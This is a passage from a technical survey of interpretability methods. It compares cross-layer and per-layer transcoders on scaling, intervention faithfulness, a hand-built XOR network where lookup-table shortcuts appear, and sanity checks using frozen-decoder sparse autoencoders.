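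Scores from different papers are not comparable. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their normalised errors of 0.2 to 0.3 are similar to those on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the highest replacement score is 0.617, but their models are smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base and the prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that Qwen3-8B-Base completed correctly, and they left out those whose next token was common, trivially easy to predict or already in the prompt.

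### The measured exponents

Zhuo and colleagues also measured how error changes with width and L0 for TopK with a shared budget. They varied the width from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer with an average of 10 active, and then varied the average from 5 to 20 at the largest width. With m for the number of latents per layer and k for the average number active per layer,

error ∝ m^(−0.16) at fixed k,  error ∝ k^(−0.13) at fixed m

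Doubling the width lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowers it by about 9%. The total width n is 36 times the per-layer width m, so the exponent is the same for either measure. TopK fixes L0 exactly, so the width sweep avoids the drift in L0 that complicates Ameisen and colleagues' results. Zhuo and colleagues trained every dictionary on the same 3.2 billion tokens because the error had levelled off by then.

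The exponent of 0.16 comes from straight-line fits on logarithmic axes without an error floor, so it is an apparent exponent. The true exponent of the reducible error could be much higher. The next table shows three curves that agree at both ends of the range, with an error of 0.2707 at the largest width.

| Assumed floor | Exponent b | Error at 8,192 latents per layer | Error at 16,384 | Error at 32,768 |
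|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.338 | 0.302 | 0.271 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.338 | 0.302 | 0.271 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.338 | 0.299 | 0.271 |

At the middle width, the curves differ by at most about 1%. A fourfold range of widths is too narrow to tell them apart, and noise in the training runs adds to the uncertainty.

Zhuo and colleagues note that their exponents are of the same order as those from Gao and colleagues' joint law for TopK autoencoders. Over the same widths, that law gives an apparent exponent of about 0.10 at k = 32 and 0.13 at k = 128. The cross-layer exponent is a little higher, but this is weak evidence that cross-layer transcoders scale better. GPT-4 is much larger than Qwen3-8B-Base, the autoencoders reconstruct a different target, and it is unclear which k to compare with a transcoder whose latents write to many layers.

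They did not repeat the sweep for JumpReLU or BatchTopK, or train any per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues' runs on the 18-layer model are therefore still the best evidence on how cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compare as width grows. The cross-layer transcoder does better throughout their 33-fold range of widths. But without published errors for each size at a common L0, we can't tell whether its advantage is a constant factor.

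## Intervention tests and models with known circuits

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations closely and still compute them by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even zero error on the training data would not rule this out, because two functions can agree on those inputs and differ on others. Comparing the original model's predictions with those of the model containing the transcoder would not rule it out either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this is a behavioural test, which two mechanisms pass equally well if they always produce the same outputs. Evidence of mechanistic faithfulness has to come from changing something inside both models and comparing the effects, or from a model whose circuit is already known.

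### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues start by building a "local replacement model" for one prompt. This is the ordinary replacement model with the reconstruction error added back at every layer and token as a constant. It also holds two things at their values on that prompt: the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The original and the replacement now agree exactly, so any later difference comes from how they respond to a change. The test has four steps:

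1. Apply the same perturbation to both models at one token, with the original model's attention patterns frozen too.
2. Run both models forward. Latents that were inactive on the prompt can become active.
3. At each later layer, subtract the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get each model's net change.
4. Compare the two net changes by cosine similarity and normalised squared error.

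The perturbation can be a latent's encoder vector, a random direction, or a change to an earlier latent. They consider the last the most realistic. Random directions may be ones the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

One layer after the intervention, the net changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If the replacement's change is r times as long as the original's and their cosine similarity is c, the normalised error is

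1 + r² − 2rc

which equals 0.4 when c = 0.8 and r = 1. So at this point the response seems to be about the right size, and most of the error is in its direction. It is still a large error for a dictionary whose reconstruction error was only 0.115.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become badly wrong. If c fell to 0.6 and the response were three times the correct size, the normalised error would be 6.4. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause this, since the original model scales down a residual stream that has grown and the local replacement model does not.

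Reconstruction error fell as width grew, but the largest dictionaries' responses to changes in earlier latents were slightly less faithful in direction and further off in size. The decline in direction was mild and might not appear in a larger test. Still, there is no sign here that the extra latents that lower reconstruction error also make the computation more faithful.

Cross-layer transcoders reconstruct clearly better than per-layer ones at equal width, but they had no clear lead in this intervention test. The two had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had lower normalised error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders may benefit later on from having shorter paths.

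A separate test checks whether attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graph and recorded how much the later latents changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Part of this agreement is built in, because with attention frozen, fixed linear weights determine the direct effect of one latent on another. Only the indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third, test the graph. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of latent pairs, because pairs from the same prompt share activations and are not independent.

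The interventions in their case studies are coarser still. They usually change several latents at once and use the layer where the effect is largest. Changing a prediction often requires setting latents to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero, which suggests that the latents capture only part of the mechanism. Such experiments can confirm that a group of latents pushes the output in the expected direction, but they provide little evidence about which architecture is more faithful.

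### Which latents respond as the MLP does

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested single layers by comparing Jacobians. An MLP's Jacobian is the matrix of how each output responds to a tiny change in each input, so this comparison covers all small perturbations at once. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only an MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as a public transcoder did. But without further training, the kept neurons had a normalised error above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. Neurons have an advantage in this test because they are parts of the MLP itself, but the result shows that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to how well a replacement matches the MLP's local response.

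Most of the transcoder's agreement with the Jacobian came from latents that nearly copy a single neuron. The other latents matched the Jacobian poorly, varied more between training runs, and stayed closer to their random starting values. The next table shows how this changes with width for TopK transcoders. A latent "recurs" if a transcoder trained from a different random start contains a close match.

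| Width | Latents that recur | Their share of activations | Share of activations from neuron copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% | 12.8% |

Width grows about 32-fold in this sweep, but the number of recurring latents only doubles, and their share of activations halves. If recurrence is a fair sign that a latent reflects the MLP's own structure, most of the latents added by greater width do not reflect it. However, the widest transcoders may be undertrained, and a latent that does not recur could still describe something real in a different way.

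### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

For ordinary language models, nobody knows the full circuit, so a disagreement between two dictionaries does not show which one is wrong. In 2026, researchers avoided this problem by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Two MLP layers do this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons:

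e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 when a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which depends only on the first layer's outputs and is 1 only when both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce all of this without the second step. Suppose it has a first-layer latent for each combination of inputs that makes any neuron fire. The latent for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 computes a − b + c − d, which is 4 for that combination and at most 2 for any other, so with a threshold of 3 it fires only for that combination. It then writes the correct outputs for both layers. The table compares this lookup table with a dictionary that copies the neurons.

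| Inputs | Combinations | Active latents, copied circuit | Active latents, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Both dictionaries have zero error, and the wrong one is sparser. The researchers found that training produces this kind of shortcut. They trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. In one run it had eight live latents, four of which each detected one way of making the whole expression true.

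Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the second step, with a second-layer latent that read only e, f, g and h. The architecture did not force this, because the raw inputs are still in the residual stream at the second layer. A per-layer transcoder can therefore also take a shortcut by reading those inputs directly, but it has to use a second-layer latent to do so.

The standard sparsity penalty is also lower for the shortcut. It depends on the norm of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers has a norm of √N, while N separate latents that each write one such vector have norms that add up to N. When both XORs are true, the copied circuit uses three latents that each write an output of length 1, for a total of 3. The lookup latent writes the same three outputs with a norm of √3, or about 1.73. For strongly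 active latents, the tanh in the penalty further reduces the amount added by the extra outputs. A TopK dictionary doesn't penalise the extra outputs at all, because it limits only the number of active latents.

The lookup table makes wrong predictions under interventions and on unusual inputs, so it isn't just another description of the original network's computation. If an experimenter deletes the first layer's output before it reaches the second layer, the original network's final output falls to 0, while the lookup table still gives 1. On the unusual input a = 1, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original neuron e outputs 1, but no latent in the lookup table reaches its threshold.

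The toy network makes shortcuts unusually easy, however, because it has only 16 inputs. A lookup table for an AND of ten XORs would need 1,024 latents for the final output alone, one for each combination of inputs that makes it true, while the two-step circuit needs 21 neurons. The experiment shows that the training objective can reward an unfaithful circuit, but not how often this happens in a language model. Faithfulness might fall with width because a wider dictionary has room for more lookups, but nobody has tested whether this explains the slight decline that Ameisen and colleagues saw.

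### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The researchers who built the toy network also looked for indirect signs of the problem in real models. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small with about 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had a similar number at every layer.

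Zhuo and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern on Qwen3-8B-Base, so a strong concentration in the first layer does not always occur. With a shared TopK budget, layer 3 had 13.8 active latents on average, more than expected from its low error. But the number peaked at layer 16, with 14.4, and in layers 5 to 27 it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). With JumpReLU, the number of active latents varied much more between layers, from 1.4 to 28.5, but also peaked at layer 16.

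The toy-network researchers compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence on the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it was spread evenly over the layers. This is weak evidence that the cross-layer transcoder skips steps, because different groups had trained the two dictionaries. Also, an early cross-layer latent's attributed influence includes everything it writes to later layers, even when it correctly merges repeated copies of one concept.

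Their most specific example is the prediction of "sell" in the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. The per-layer graph contains latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so their role does not seem limited to memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, so that graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

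The choice of dictionary can therefore change the explanation a researcher arrives at, but this example doesn't show which explanation is right. The model might use a lookup here, with the per-layer transcoders adding steps that matter little. A single example also can't show how often such disagreements occur.

A task with a partly known circuit offers a firmer reference. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the year-comparison task that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied with per-layer transcoders. Earlier work had identified neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a ReLU cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents over all layers to test whether it recovered this behaviour.

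The transcoder had relevant latents, but they worked differently from the neurons. The most influential latent for one output promoted large numbers regardless of the year in the prompt, so it supported "62" even after "90". Another was active only for years ending in 06 to 14 and promoted completions between about 10 and 30. The transcoder may split one comparison into many narrow cases, which could still produce the right answer together. Goodfire chose the latents from a graph for a single prompt containing the year 1711, so latents specialised for that range were more likely to appear. Goodfire also measured what each latent writes instead of intervening on the circuit, so the results show that the latents differ from the neurons but don't establish that the transcoder as a whole is unfaithful.

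### Merging repeated steps and training for faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk of skipped steps, but they also think merging repeated amplification into one latent makes the graph easier to read and less likely to break. If a per-layer dictionary lacks a latent for one link in a chain of amplification, a researcher can't trace the influence any further back.

In the paper's per-layer graph for a prompt about Copenhagen, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

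One proposed test of whether a merge is legitimate is to block the signal between two layers and see whether the behaviour survives. But this may not distinguish amplification from a real intermediate step, because both depend on the later layer reading what the earlier one wrote. It also helps to compare the layers' output directions. If they are nearly perpendicular, the later layer is transforming the concept, not just amplifying it.

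Researchers have proposed several changes to training:

- **Charging for each layer separately.** The penalty would add up the decoder norms layer by layer. In the toy example, this raises the lookup latent's cost from 1.73 to 2.41, still below the copied circuit's 3. One researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.
- **Limiting how far a latent can write.** If each latent wrote only to its own layer and the next five, a 36-layer model would need 201 decoder matrices instead of 666. This would prevent long jumps, but not the toy network's shortcut, which skips only one layer.
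- **Matching Jacobians.** *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a penalty on differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and the original model. This targets the response to small changes directly.
- **Tying latents to neurons.** Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders whose latents are sparse combinations of the MLP's neurons, at little cost in reconstruction error.

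An experiment in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) suggests that objectives beyond reconstruction can matter. The paper trains sparse adapters to imitate the layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then swaps some of the original layers for the adapted ones. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the error in the model's internal activations stayed low, but the KL divergence after a partial swap rose substantially, so low error did not guarantee that the adapted layers could work with the original ones.

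### Dictionaries kept near their random starting point

Intervention tests are resource-intensive, so most comparisons of architectures rely on standard evaluations of interpretability and usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests whether good scores on these evaluations require learned directions. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. In the "soft-frozen" version, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, while in the fully frozen version the decoder vectors could not change.

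The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is for the single best latent. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Dictionary | Normalised error | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
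| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.148 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.211 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.422 | 0.694 | 0.551 |

The soft-frozen dictionaries matched the trained ones on editing and came close on probing. They also came close on automated interpretability, where soft-frozen BatchTopK scored 0.88 and the trained version scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these evaluations cannot establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

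The gap in reconstruction is much larger than it looks, although they describe it in the same way. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary has an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the trained one, and its error is 45% higher. If error falls with width at about the rate measured for TopK on this model, the soft-frozen dictionary would need roughly 15 times as many latents to match the trained one. Across layers, models and types of restriction, the trained dictionaries had significantly lower error in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better probing in only 21 and significantly better editing in 20.

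"Near random" also understates how much the soft-frozen decoder can learn. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that value, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 raised error to 0.309 but lowered the editing score only to 0.681. The evaluations are therefore insensitive to large changes in the decoder, even if the soft-frozen directions aren't really random.

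A lead of a few hundredths on probing or editing is therefore poor evidence that one architecture has better latents than another. The two trained architectures here differ by 0.017 on probing, less than the variation between training runs. SAEBench rankings based on such scores need the same caution. Differences in reconstruction error are real, but they don't show that the latents are better either. The soft-frozen dictionaries explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, so a better activation function can make up for severely restricted decoder directions.

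Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, and trained four architectures on them with the correct width and L0. All four had a normalised error of about 0.29, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly those that occurred most often. Architectures with the same error can therefore differ greatly in the features they recover. TopK's advantage may be specific to this dataset, in which features occur independently, since frozen TopK dictionaries also scored close to trained ones on Gemma.

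Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen versions of any new architecture and reporting how much better the trained version performs. They did not run this control on transcoders, where it would be especially useful because the case that transcoders have better latents than SAEs rests partly on automated interpretability scores.
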